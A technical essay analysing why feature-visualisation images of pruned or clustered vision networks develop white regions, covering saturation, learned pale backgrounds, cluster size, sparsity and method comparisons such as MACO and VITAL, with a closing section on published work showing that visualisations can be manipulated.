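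The outcome can depend on a single pixel. If one value in the same image had reached 1.0, the background would have become (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5 and looked mid-grey. Stretching each colour channel separately can also remove a tint. A beige background with red at 0.6, green at 0.5 and blue at 0.4 turns pure white if these are the highest values in their channels.

Input normalisation can also cause white regions. Many classifiers expect each colour value x as u = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that colour in the training photographs. If the program optimises u without limits, it has to convert the result back with x = σu + μ before displaying it. With illustrative values of μ = 0.45 and σ = 0.225, u = 3 becomes 1.125, which is above the maximum of 1 for a photograph, and clipping shows it as white. This is another form of saturation, but here the network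 did receive an extreme value.

Mistakes in the conversion can turn ordinary grey white. If the program skips the conversion and only clips u to the range from 0 to 1, every pixel with a true value above 0.675 appears white. If it adds the mean to an image from which the mean was never subtracted, a mid-grey of 0.55 becomes 0.55 + 0.45 = 1. These examples are hypothetical, and no published visualisation is known to contain either mistake.

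Transparency maps can whiten a picture even when all the code is correct. *VITAL* and *Unlocking Feature Visualization* both average the pixel gradients over the run and hide the areas where they were small. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives the usual formula for placing a partly transparent image on a background:

result = image × α + background × (1 − α)

A mid-grey pixel with an opacity α of 0.05 on a white page has a brightness of 0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 0.975. So areas that the optimisation hardly changed look white in print, and a reader who missed the caption could take them for something the network responds to.

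Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can also produce overexposed images. *Adaptive Sampling Scheduler* (2025) reports that strong guidance towards the requested content pushes most values close to the maximum, and that the usual clipping and rescaling only partly repairs the result. The comparison is loose because this process is not activation maximisation, but in both cases, once many values have reached the maximum, no display setting can recover the differences between them.

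### Pale backgrounds as a learned feature

The white regions may instead accurately show what the network responds to. If photographers usually show a class against a pale background, a classifier can gain accuracy by using the background. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call this a spurious cue, one that correlates with the label without causing it. Their example is a highway behind a car. Ordinary training doesn't stop a model from relying on such cues, and high accuracy on similar test photographs won't reveal that it does.

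As a rough illustration, suppose 80% of aeroplane photographs and 30% of the others have a pale background. If the classifier combines independent cues correctly, a pale background should raise the aeroplane logit, relative to the others, by ln(0.8/0.3), or about 1. This contribution is modest, but the weight on background brightness will be positive, so activation maximisation will brighten the background.

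Here the learned-feature account and saturation each explain part of the result. The photographs explain why the weight is positive, and saturation explains why the sky ends at 1.0 when real skies might average 0.8. In the linear case only the sign of the weight matters, so a slight preference for pale skies can produce the same white area as a strong one. The amount of white is therefore a poor measure of how much the classification depends on it.

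Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) published the best examples of white backgrounds in optimised class images, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. They used an intact variant of AlexNet to show the different kinds of picture that one class neuron responds to. For each class, they sorted roughly 1,300 training photographs into ten groups by the network's internal activations, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group, and started an optimisation from each average. The results include a red bell pepper, a bow tie, a pool table and a fishing reel, all on white. Since the network was intact, these images show that white regions don't require a subnetwork.

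It is less clear whether those neurons respond to the white. An average of 15 photographs with white backgrounds is itself white around the edges, so the white may be left over from the starting image. The same bell pepper neuron also produced a pepper on a dark background, and the fishing reel neuron produced reels on dark, ocean-blue and forest-green backgrounds. White backgrounds are therefore possible for these classes but not necessary. *VITAL* reports a similar result for the mushroom class "agaric". When it matched all activations to those of real photographs, the image included the surroundings. When it weighted each activation by its estimated contribution to the class score, mainly the mushroom's cap remained, which suggests that the rest had come from the photographs and contributed little to the decision.

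### What happens when the start image changes

Repeating the optimisation from grey, black and white start images should distinguish between some of these explanations. In the simplest case, a region that turns white from a grey start should behave as follows.

| Account | Black start | White start |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation with constant signs | White | White |
| Untouched pixels that the display turned white | Black | White |
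| Learned pale background | White, around the object | White, around the object |

The second row applies if the display rescales each image so that its minimum value is black and its maximum is white. An untouched black background is then the minimum and stays black. In the raw values, the same region would be grey, black and white in turn, matching the start images.

In a real network, a pixel can saturate fully and still depend on the start image, so a region that changes from white to black between runs may still have been changed by the optimisation. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains why optimisation can end in different places using the function L(z) = (z² − 1)², which has two equally good minima, at −1 and 1. If −1 stands for black and 1 for white, a start slightly darker than mid-grey ends black, a start slightly lighter ends white, and a start at exactly mid-grey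 doesn't move, because the slope there is zero.

Nguyen and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in the same network. Images optimised for class neurons mostly kept the general colours and layout of their starting images, but not the details. Images for many neurons in the two fully connected layers below the class outputs changed much more. One of these neurons produced much the same yellow dog whether the optimisation began from a white photocopier or a truck. Images for class neurons also sometimes moved far from their starting images, as when optimising for the ostrich neuron turned averages of other animals into ostriches.

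Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that different random starts often converge to similar images. But random noise always has about the same average brightness, so starting from all-black and all-white images is a much stricter test of whether the result depends on the starting image. There is also no neutral starting colour because, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, every model learns its own set of features, so no single image can carry zero information for all of them. For example, a white start may already activate a network that has learned to associate a class with pale skies, while a black start may leave the same network's neurons inactive, with no gradient to follow.

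## How cluster size and sparsity could each produce white regions

Anand and colleagues suggested that cluster size and sparsity could cause white regions, but didn't work out how. Their clusters were of photographs, though the number of neurons could matter too. A large cluster of neurons can outweigh the penalty that keeps pixels near grey, or its neurons' slight shared preference for brightness can add up. Sparsity can leave pixels with no effect on the objective, or remove inhibition that would have kept them darker. These four explanations are derived from simple models, with illustrative numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody appears to have measured the same quantities in a subnetwork whose image contains white regions.

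### A sum that outgrows its penalty

Suppose that n neurons all have the same gradient g at a pixel with value x, and that a penalty of (λ/2)(x − 0.5)² pulls the pixel towards mid-grey. If the objective is the sum of the activations, the part that depends on this pixel is

ngx − (λ/2)(x − 0.5)²

Its slope is ng − λ(x − 0.5), which is zero at

x = 0.5 + ng/λ

Clipping reduces any result above 1 to 1. With g = 0.02 and λ = 1, one neuron gives a pixel value of 0.52, which looks mid-grey. Ten neurons give 0.7, and 25 give 1.0, which is white. If the objective is the mean, n drops out of the formula and the pixel stays at 0.52 whatever the cluster size.

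Cluster size matters here only because a larger cluster increases the sum but not the penalty. Multiplying a single neuron's activation by 25 would whiten the pixel just as much.

The gradients of the 25 neurons also need to have the same sign. If they all have size 0.02 but random signs, their total typically grows with √n instead of n, so 25 neurons move the pixel by about 0.1, to 0.6 or 0.4. About 625 neurons would be needed to reach the end of the range, and they would make the pixel black as often as white.

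Summing over neurons can whiten an image faster even without a penalty. In the plain update that Zhu and Cangelosi give, a larger objective means larger steps. With a step size of 0.1, one neuron raises the pixel by 0.002 per step, which takes it from 0.5 to 0.7 after 100 steps. With 25 aligned neurons, the pixel is white after ten steps. The Adam optimiser largely removes this difference because it rescales its steps, so multiplying the whole objective by 25 hardly changes them. Adam doesn't remove the effect of the penalty, since the best value of x doesn't depend on the optimiser.

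Hod and colleagues used Adam with no penalty, so neither version could explain white regions in their cluster images. In other work, either version might apply, depending on settings that papers often leave out. Nguyen and colleagues note that activation maximisation often needs different settings for different architectures. A researcher who retunes λ for each subnetwork might raise it in proportion to n and cancel the size effect, or lower it for some clusters and create an effect unrelated to size.

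### Slight preferences that add up

Taking the mean doesn't help if the neurons share a weak tendency towards brightness. Suppose their gradients at a pixel vary independently around a small positive mean μ, with standard deviation σ. The sum of n gradients then has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n, and the share of colour values with a positive total is approximately

share = Φ(√n · μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Dividing the total by n doesn't change its sign, so without a penalty the mean gives the same share as the sum.

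The table uses μ/σ = 0.1. The last two columns assume that every value saturates and that red, green and blue are independent.

| Neurons | Values that rise | White pixels | Black pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 16% | 10% |
| 17 | 66% | 29% | 4% |
| 100 | 84% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 98% | 93% | 0.001% |

A single neuron in this model is almost equally likely to push a pixel towards white or black, yet 400 of them together produce an almost entirely white image. If μ were negative, the same calculation would give an almost entirely black image, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why μ is positive.

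One possible cause of white regions is a class whose images have pale backgrounds, if the neurons in the cluster mostly serve that class. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, even for networks trained to form modules. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues report clusters that specialise in particular labels, such as one that is necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. However, in another abstract for the same project, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues state that the clustered models do not show more task specialisation.

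The ReLU could also cause white regions, whatever the class. Suppose the first-layer neurons have no bias and random weights that average zero, and the visualisation starts from uniform mid-grey, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each neuron's total is then half the sum of its weights, so it is active only if that sum is positive. Inactive neurons have no gradient, so the gradient comes only from neurons whose weights are positive on average. For active neurons with m inputs, μ/σ is about 0.8/√m, which is 0.15 for a 3 by 3 filter over three colours (27 inputs) and 0.014 for a neuron connected to all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image. If the program first subtracts the average brightness from the pixels, mid-grey becomes roughly zero and the effect mostly disappears.

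Independence is the weakest assumption in this model, because researchers pick the neurons in a cluster precisely for being related. If each pair of gradients has correlation ρ, the formula becomes

share = Φ(√n · μ / (σ√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)))

With ρ = 0.05, the share is 66% instead of 84% for a cluster of 100 neurons, and 67% instead of 98% for 400 neurons. Adding more neurons never raises it above about 67%. Once the share levels off, the image mainly shows the light and dark pattern that the neurons have in common.

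Hod and colleagues' image scores suggest that this correction matters for some clusters. They measured how strongly a single optimised image could excite a cluster, and did the same for random groups of the same size. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, clusters based on correlated activations scored roughly twice as high as random groups. In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, clusters made the same way scored slightly lower than random groups. The independent model is therefore more accurate for random groups than for real clusters, and its error probably varies between networks.

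Hod and colleagues square the correlations before clustering, so two neurons that always respond in opposite ways can end up in the same cluster. When they averaged neurons' correlation pictures, they had to flip the sign of some pictures so that such neurons didn't cancel out. Their optimised images avoid the cancellation by using absolute values, but this can itself favour white. For example, suppose a pixel's brightness is x, with black as zero, and one neuron's total is x while another's is −x. The totals always add up to zero, but their absolute values add up to 2x, which is largest when the pixel is white. If zero stands for mid-grey instead, the sum of absolute values is equally large for white and black.

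### Pixels that lose every connection

In a sparse network, some pixels may have no connection left to the objective. Take a greyscale image and a first layer of n neurons, each initially connected to every pixel. If pruning keeps each connection independently with probability p, a pixel loses all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 16 neurons and a density of 0.05, the chance that an input value loses all its connections is 44%. A pixel in a colour image is cut off only if its red, green and blue values all lose their connections, and the chance of that is 9%. *PHEW* (2020), which presents a method for building sparse networks without training data, gives the equivalent probability for a neuron with N possible inputs losing all of them as xᴺ, where x is the share of connections removed.

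A pixel with a connection can still be cut off if the neuron at the other end has lost all its outgoing connections. Suppose the next layer also has 16 neurons and the same density. Then 44% of the first-layer neurons have no outgoing connections, and the useful density of the first layer is 0.05 × 0.56 = 0.028. The share of untouched greyscale pixels rises to (1 − 0.028)¹⁶, or 63%. If these pixels are scattered at random, they start to join into one patch that spans the image once their share passes about 59%, as it does here.

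Dead ends can be very common. *Connectivity Matters* (2021) found that in networks pruned with the LAMP method, at least nine in ten of the surviving connections could be inactive. SynFlow, another pruning method, removes inactive connections while pruning and leaves hardly any. Two subnetworks with the same reported density can therefore differ greatly in how many pixels still affect the output.

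Real pruning doesn't choose connections at random either. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on small ImageNet photographs. They repeatedly removed the 30% of remaining weights closest to zero and trained the network again. With 1% of the weights left, random removal would give each first-layer neuron around 31 connections. Instead, a minority of neurons kept far more, mostly to pixels close to one another, and accuracy fell fastest when Pellegrini and Biroli removed these neurons.

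They also found more connections towards the centre and the edges of the image. Such uneven coverage increases the number of untouched pixels. In the example with 16 neurons, suppose half the pixels keep each connection with probability 0.09 and the other half with 0.01. The average density is still 0.05, but the share of untouched pixels rises from 44% to 54%, and most of them are in the sparse half. Uneven pruning could therefore leave whole regions untouched more often than random pruning at the same density.

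The pattern depended on the amount of training data. When Pellegrini and Biroli used only a few per cent of the photographs, the number of connections per neuron was almost exactly what random pruning would produce. They point out that even 5% of their data is more than CIFAR-10 contains, so the random model may suit CIFAR-10 networks better. This is a guess, though, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and many more photographs of each.

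Sparsity alone also isn't enough to leave large areas of the image untouched if the layer is wide. With 1,024 neurons and random pruning, keeping 1% of the weights would disconnect about 0.003% of colour values, and keeping 0.3% would disconnect about 5%. Large untouched areas are more plausible in a small subnetwork that is also sparse. Even then, the white would have to come from the start image or the display software.

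### Pruning that removes inhibition

Pruning can also turn a grey pixel white by removing connections that would darken it. A path is a chain of connections from a pixel to the objective. If every neuron along a path is active, the path adds the product of its weights to the pixel's gradient. Suppose a pixel has five paths that contribute +1 each and five that contribute −1 each. These contributions cancel, so the gradient is zero and the pixel stays grey. If pruning removes four of the negative paths, the gradient becomes 5 − 1 = 4 and the pixel turns white.

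Random pruning would rarely have this result. If it removes four of the ten paths, all four are negative in only 2.4% of cases. The remaining paths still cancel in 48% of cases, and in the rest the gradient is negative as often as positive. Random pruning can therefore saturate pixels that used to be balanced, but it is as likely to turn them white as black.

Pruning favours positive contributions if it keeps whatever raises the class score, but many methods use other criteria. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) tested three scores for deciding which connections to keep, including ActGrad. All three use absolute values, so a path that contributes −1 scores as high as one that contributes +1. Pellegrini and Biroli pruned by weight magnitude, which doesn't favour positive weights either. In the well-connected neurons they examined, positive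 and negative weights alternated across neighbouring lines or patches, which should produce bright and dark stripes instead of a large white area.

Hamblin and colleagues also found a case where pruning preserved inhibition. One AlexNet filter responds to circles and has negative activations for right-angled corners. They pruned the network to preserve the filter's response to one such corner, and the remaining subnetwork still gave negative activations for right-angled corners of different sizes.

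However, using absolute values keeps inhibitory neurons from being pruned only if they are active in the photographs used for scoring. For example, the earlier response ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.6) is highest at a grey of 0.6, and its second neuron is active only when the pixel is brighter than that. If the pixel never exceeds 0.6 in the photographs of a class, this neuron's activation is zero in all of them. Its ActGrad score is therefore also zero, and pruning removes it. The remaining response, ReLU(x), is highest when the pixel is white.

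The pruned network in this example responds to the class photographs exactly as the full network did. Hamblin and colleagues' main test is the correlation between activations before and after pruning, and the pruned network would score perfectly if the test used only those photographs. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class, and some of these would presumably contain pale pixels in the right place and so reveal the difference. The subnetworks for narrower targets, such as a filter's response to terrier faces, are more exposed to the problem because Hamblin and colleagues selected them using only the relevant photographs.

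This makes the choice of photographs at least as important as the density. Anand and colleagues' continuous sparsification and Wang and colleagues' gates also learn from photographs outside the target group. If those photographs have pale areas that the full network suppresses, removing the suppression raises the loss. Lost inhibition is therefore less likely in both sets of subnetworks than in ones selected using a single class. It is still possible, because an optimised image can be far brighter over a large area than any photograph in the training set.

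Removing negative weights also makes saturation more certain in general. If every weight after the first layer is zero or positive, the objective is convex, which means its slope never decreases along any straight line from one image to another. When each pixel has a fixed range, a convex function always has a best image in which every value is at one end of its range. This result doesn't assume a linear response, unlike the earlier derivation of saturation. It also applies to the summed activations of any group of first-layer neurons, in a pruned or unpruned network. It doesn't determine which values go up and which go down, so a mostly white image would still need one of the other causes.

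### Shared weights and biases

Most of these calculations treat each connection from a pixel as a separate weight. But convolutional layers share their weights across positions, so brightening and disconnection each affect either nearly all pixels or nearly none.

Suppose a 3 by 3 filter moves one pixel at a time and the objective is its activation summed over the whole image. While the filter is active everywhere, all pixels away from the border have the same gradient for a given colour, which is the sum of the filter's nine weights for that colour. In a 32 by 32 image, 900 pixels therefore brighten or darken together in each colour. For a cluster of 100 filters, the 84% in the table above is then the chance that a whole colour rises almost everywhere, rather than the share of values that rise within one image. A white region of 900 pixels can therefore depend on the signs of just three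 gradients, one for each colour, so its size is a poor measure of how strong the evidence for a preference is.

A simple case shows how the ReLU tends to select positive weights. Suppose the filter has no bias, the image starts as uniform grey, and the weight sums for red, green and blue are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. All three sums are positive for one filter in eight and negative for another one in eight. But if all three are negative, the filter is inactive and the image doesn't change. Half the filters are active, so one active filter in four turns the interior white and none turns it black. As before, this works only if the program doesn't subtract the average brightness first.

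Disconnected pixels are also a poor explanation for white patches because each filter uses the same weights across the whole image. If pruning removes single weights, a colour is cut off from a filter only when all nine of its weights are gone. With 16 filters and a density of 0.05, the chance that a colour is cut off from every filter is 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 0.06%. Hamblin and colleagues instead remove whole kernels, each containing all the weights that connect one input channel to one filter. The chance is then 44% again, but the colour is lost across the entire image. If blue stays at 0.5 while red and green rise to 1, the image is pale yellow, with no separate white region.

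AlexNet's first-layer filters move four pixels at a time, so any gaps in their coverage would repeat every four pixels as a fine grid. Missing first-layer weights are therefore unlikely to have caused the large white spots that Anand and colleagues saw in AlexNet. Inactive neurons could still leave large areas untouched, because a neuron can be active in one part of the image and inactive in another.

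Pruning can cause that inactivity through the biases. In the formula that Hamblin and colleagues give for a convolutional layer, each filter sums the contributions of its kernels and adds one bias. If pruning removes most of the kernels but leaves the bias unchanged, the balance between them changes. For example, a neuron with ten weights of 0.1 and a bias of −0.3 has a total of 0.2 on a mid-grey image. With only two of the weights left, the total is −0.2, and even on a white image it is −0.1. The neuron can never become active, so it passes no gradient to the pixels still connected to it and leaves them unchanged. The bias correction that Hobson used would add 0.4 for the eight missing weights if their inputs are usually mid-grey, which restores the total of 0.2 and the gradient.

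### Opposite effects of cluster size

Cluster size could therefore cause white regions in two opposite ways. One explanation is that gradients add up in a large cluster and saturate the pixels, so white regions should grow with the number of neurons. The other is that many pixels in a small or sparse cluster have no gradient, so white regions should shrink as neurons are added, provided that the untouched pixels look white. An experiment would fit one of these explanations whether it found more white in larger clusters or less.

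The effects of size and density are also hard to tell apart, because both change the number of connections each pixel keeps. A pixel keeps np connections on average, and for small p the chance of keeping none is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. The table combines random pruning with the earlier model of slight preferences, again with μ/σ = 0.1 and a greyscale image.

| Neurons | Density | Connections per pixel | Untouched | Rising | Falling |
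|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| 64 | 0.0125 | 0.8 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 1% | 58% | 41% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0% | 84% | 16% |

Sixteen neurons at a density of 0.05 give almost the same image statistics as 64 neurons at a quarter of that density. The two subnetworks with 100 connections per pixel are just as hard to tell apart, although one is four times as large. So the share of white can at best indicate the number of connections per pixel, and even that depends on the start image. In this model, if every connected pixel saturates, the share of white from a grey start rises with the number of connections per pixel, from about 31% to 58% and then 84%. From a white start, unconnected pixels also count as white, so the share falls from about 75% to 59% before rising to 84%.

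Changing the size of a cluster can also change its density. When a researcher switches off all the other clusters, the remaining neurons lose the inputs that came from them. Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into two clusters, and about 60% of the squared weight was on connections within them. Isolating one of these clusters would therefore remove, on average, about 40% of the squared weight going into its neurons. The loss is greater with more and smaller clusters, because less of the weight is within clusters. In a random split into four, only a quarter is. Comparing large and small clusters in an ordinary network therefore also compares different densities, unless training has already pushed the weights between clusters close to zero.

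## Experiments that change the image method and keep the network fixed

If a researcher changes only the optimisation method and the image gains or loses white, the subnetwork's size and sparsity can't explain the difference. Researchers have compared methods on the same network in several studies, but they scored the images for realism or usefulness rather than for how much of each image was white, so most of their evidence on white regions is indirect.

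### The 2017 comparison of methods

*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods known in 2017 on a scale from weak to strong constraints. At the weak end, the optimisation can produce any image. Penalties on fine detail, random shifts and rotations, and learned generators impose progressively stronger constraints. At the strong end, the researcher selects real photographs instead of optimising an image. Stronger constraints make the images more natural, but the images may also include things that merely tend to accompany what the network responds to. Olah and colleagues warn that with a learned generator it can be unclear what came from the network and what from the generator. For example, a generator trained on product photographs might put a white background behind a bow tie that the network would recognise on any background.

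They also compared three directions in which an optimiser can step to improve the same objective. The first was the plain gradient. The second used only the gradient's sign, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moved by the same amount. The third was the gradient in a decorrelated Fourier representation. The sign steps increased fine-grained noise, while the Fourier steps reduced it.

Sign steps should also speed up saturation. In the earlier example, a pixel with a weight of 0.01 took 500 plain steps to go from mid-grey to white, but it would take only five sign steps of 0.1. The Adam optimiser behaves much like sign steps when the gradient is steady. Hod and colleagues used Adam on plain pixels for 100 steps, so at a learning rate of 0.005 or more, even a very weak, steady gradient could have turned a grey pixel white.

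Olah and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no scores. They note that the settings involved make a fair comparison difficult. They also couldn't tell whether the Fourier representation only speeds up the optimisation or leads it to a different maximum. If it only speeds up the optimisation, a pixel optimiser should eventually produce the same white regions; otherwise, the regions may differ however long both methods run.

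### How MACO fixes the strength of each wave

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues first used the ordinary Fourier method to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. On average, these images contained much more fine detail than photographs do. Images from older networks such as VGG didn't have this problem.

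Their method, MACO, writes each Fourier coefficient as z = re^(iφ), where r is the strength (magnitude) of a wave and φ is its phase. It then works as follows:

1. Average the strength of each wave over a large set of photographs. This gives r, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Convert r and the current phases into an image.
3. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, cut out a random crop and enlarge it to full size.
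4. Run the result through the network, compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the phases, and update only the phases.

The last three steps repeat 256 times. In symbols, with A for the objective, τ for the random noise and crop, and F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform, MACO looks for

φ* = argmax over φ of the average over τ of A(τ(F⁻¹(re^(iφ))))

For example, a wave of strength 0.2 adds 0.2·cos(θ + φ) to a pixel, where θ depends on the pixel's position. Changing φ moves the wave's bright bands across the image, but the wave never adds more than 0.2.

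Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the ordinary Fourier method and a plain pixel method. With each method, they made 500 images that each maximised the logit of an ImageNet class, in two vision transformers and a convolutional network, ResNetV2. In ResNetV2, the average distance between the images and photographs of the class, measured on the network's internal activations, was 1,248 for MACO, 1,837 for Fourier and 1,933 for pixels. The methods differed much less on FID, which measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a set of photographs. MACO scored 313, Fourier 318 and pixels 346. Six other classifiers also recognised the intended class more often in MACO's images than in the Fourier images, by 11 to 70 percentage points.

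The comparison doesn't isolate the fixed strengths, because the Fourier and pixel methods used ten random transformations while MACO used two different ones. A smaller experiment on one of the transformers, FlexiViT, comes closer. Fel and colleagues removed MACO's other components one after another:

| Version | Distance from class photographs | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
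| Without the transparency map | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| Also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| Also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two stripped-down versions, in the fourth and last rows. Fixing the strengths brings the images closer to the class photographs (707 against 736), but makes the FID slightly worse (325 against 313). Much of MACO's advantage therefore seems to come from the crops and noise. Removing the crops alone raises the FID from 208 to 299.

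The supplement to MACO shows images for nine ImageNet classes, made from the same unpruned ResNet50 with MACO and with the Fourier baseline, and describes the baseline's images as "overexposed". This may be the closest published parallel to the white spots that Anand and colleagues saw, and it shows that overexposure doesn't require a sparse subnetwork. Lucent, which Anand and colleagues used, also has a Fourier parameterisation by default. But the supplement gives no brightness measurements, and "overexposed" could mean a pale haze or harsh contrast instead of large white patches. The two methods also used different transformations here, so something other than MACO's fixed frequency strengths may explain the difference.

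### Whether fixed magnitudes prevent white regions

Fel and colleagues don't discuss brightness, but the formula does limit it. Fixing the strength of the zero-frequency coefficient at a typical value for photographs also fixes the average brightness of the image. The strengths of the other waves together determine the variance of the pixel values, by a result called Parseval's theorem. For a greyscale image with mean m and standard deviation s, Cantelli's inequality then limits the share of pixels at or above 0.95:

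white share ≤ s² / (s² + (0.95 − m)²)

With illustrative values of m = 0.45 and s = 0.25, the limit is 0.0625 / 0.3125, or 20%. This rules out an all-white image and the earlier example with a white share of 29%. The mean and variance still allow a fairly large white patch, since both are correct when a fifth of the pixels are at 0.95 and the rest at 0.325. The fixed strengths of the individual waves also restrict which patterns can occur, so the real limit may be lower.

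The limit applies to the whole image, but the network receives only one crop at a time. A crop covering a quarter of the image could contain the entire white patch and be 80% white. MACO can therefore still reward large pale areas within a crop.

The limit also depends on the software. Suppose the program subtracts the average brightness of all photographs before it measures the strengths. The zero-frequency strength is then the typical difference between one photograph's brightness and that average, say 0.1, and the phase determines whether the image is lighter or darker than average. If it is lighter, m is 0.55 and the limit rises to 28%. If the program applies a sigmoid or rescales the image after the inverse transform, the limit no longer applies to the final image.

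If white regions disappear under MACO, that is therefore weak evidence against a learned pale background, because the constraint may have removed them. MACO may well be unable to produce Nguyen and colleagues' bell pepper on white, even if the network does respond to the white. This is because MACO takes its frequency strengths from photographs in general, and product photographs may be much brighter. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that an image may have to depart from the statistics of natural photographs to reveal a spurious feature.

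A white region that remains when the average brightness is fixed is more informative, because the optimisation has to darken other areas to keep it. For example, let a and b be the brightness of the two halves of an image, and let the objective be 2a + b. Without a constraint, both halves turn white. If the average brightness has to stay at 0.5, the best image has a = 1 and b = 0. White then marks the half where brightness raises the objective most. The black half is misleading, though, because brightening it would also raise the objective.

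### How VITAL copies the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the objective as well as the constraints. It makes the image's activations resemble those caused by a set of reference photographs, rather than maximising them. The references are 50 random training photographs of the class when visualising a class, and the image patches that most excite the neuron when visualising a neuron inside the network.

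VITAL compares the activations with a procedure called sort matching. For each channel, it sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest. It does the same for each reference photograph and averages the sorted lists. Then it penalises the squared differences between values of the same rank:

L = (1/n) Σ (z₍ᵢ₎ − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest activation in the optimised image, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th value in the averaged list, and n is the number of positions. If the image's activations are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and the averaged values from the photographs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the loss is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16)/3 = 0.06. Reducing the loss lowers the 0.9, whereas activation maximisation would keep raising it.

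This should limit white regions. Suppose a channel's activation is 1 on white areas and 0 elsewhere, and white covers 20% of every reference photograph. An image that is 60% white then differs from the averaged list at 40% of the ranks, so the optimisation should reduce the white. But sorting discards position, so this channel doesn't control where the white goes. Averaging can also distort the target. If half the photographs are 40% white and the others have no white, the averaged list is 0.5 at 40% of the ranks. Matching it might produce a large pale grey area that appears in none of the photographs.

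Görgün, Schiele and Fischer compared VITAL with earlier methods in five intact networks. For ResNet50, they measured how often ResNet50 and CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, each recognised the intended class. CLIP recognised 69% of real photographs in the same test. DeepInversion, one of the earlier methods, also matches activation statistics but optimises the class output directly.

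| Method | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |

MACO's score looks surprisingly low compared with Fel and colleagues' results, where other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the images from ResNetV2. The networks were different, but the settings may also have contributed. When Görgün, Schiele and Fischer enlarged MACO's images from 224 to 1,024 pixels on a side, ResNet50's recognition rate fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. If resolution can affect recognition this much, it is risky to treat a white region as a property of the network after testing only one configuration.

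VITAL also uses total variation and an L2 penalty for some images. The L2 penalty should darken the image if zero means black, or pull it towards the average colour if the program has subtracted that colour first. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer varied the strength of both penalties for neurons inside ResNet50. They published the resulting images to show the effect on noise and small artefacts, but no measurements. Both penalties should affect white areas, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

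### Images that differ from a network's normal behaviour

These comparisons still assume that a good optimised image shows how the network treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this assumption by building networks for which it is false. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised images, together with units that use its verdict E (1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image). If F is the activation of the original unit, D the activation of an unrelated one, and k a large constant, the new unit computes

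A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F + kE − k)

Suppose the unrelated unit D = 3, the original unit F = 8 and k = 100. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A is 8, the same as the original unit. For an optimised image, the second term is zero and A is 3, so the optimisation follows the unrelated unit. With this circuit on every class output of Inception-V1, the optimised images showed the wrong classes, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, a different technique made the optimised images for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the accuracy.

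In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues steered a ResNet-50's optimised images towards a chosen picture without changing the architecture. The images' similarity to that picture rose from 0.53 to 0.69, while the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

An optimised image can therefore contain something that the unit ignores in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues could make a unit display the Mona Lisa, so they could presumably have made it display a white rectangle. Nobody tampered with the network that Anand and colleagues pruned, but pruning may accidentally change a network's response to very unusual images, because pruning methods usually check only its response to photographs. This is a conjecture, but it fits the earlier example in which pruning removes a neuron that only responds to very bright pixels.

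The Mona Lisa experiment also involved saturation. Geirhos and colleagues copied each target picture into the weights of one filter as large as the image, so the unit's response was linear. They stopped these runs after 6 or 32 steps instead of their usual 512, because longer runs gave similar but "oversaturated" images. If the copied pixel values ran from 0 to 1, every weight was zero or positive, so the image that activates the unit most is almost entirely white, even though the unit's weights form a detailed portrait. The portrait would then be visible only because pixels in its bright parts increase faster and the run stops early.

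Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They optimised ten images for each of ten random classes and compared the activations in every layer with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Most of the network therefore responded to an optimised image of a cat and a photograph of a cat about as differently as it would to photographs of a cat and a pizza.

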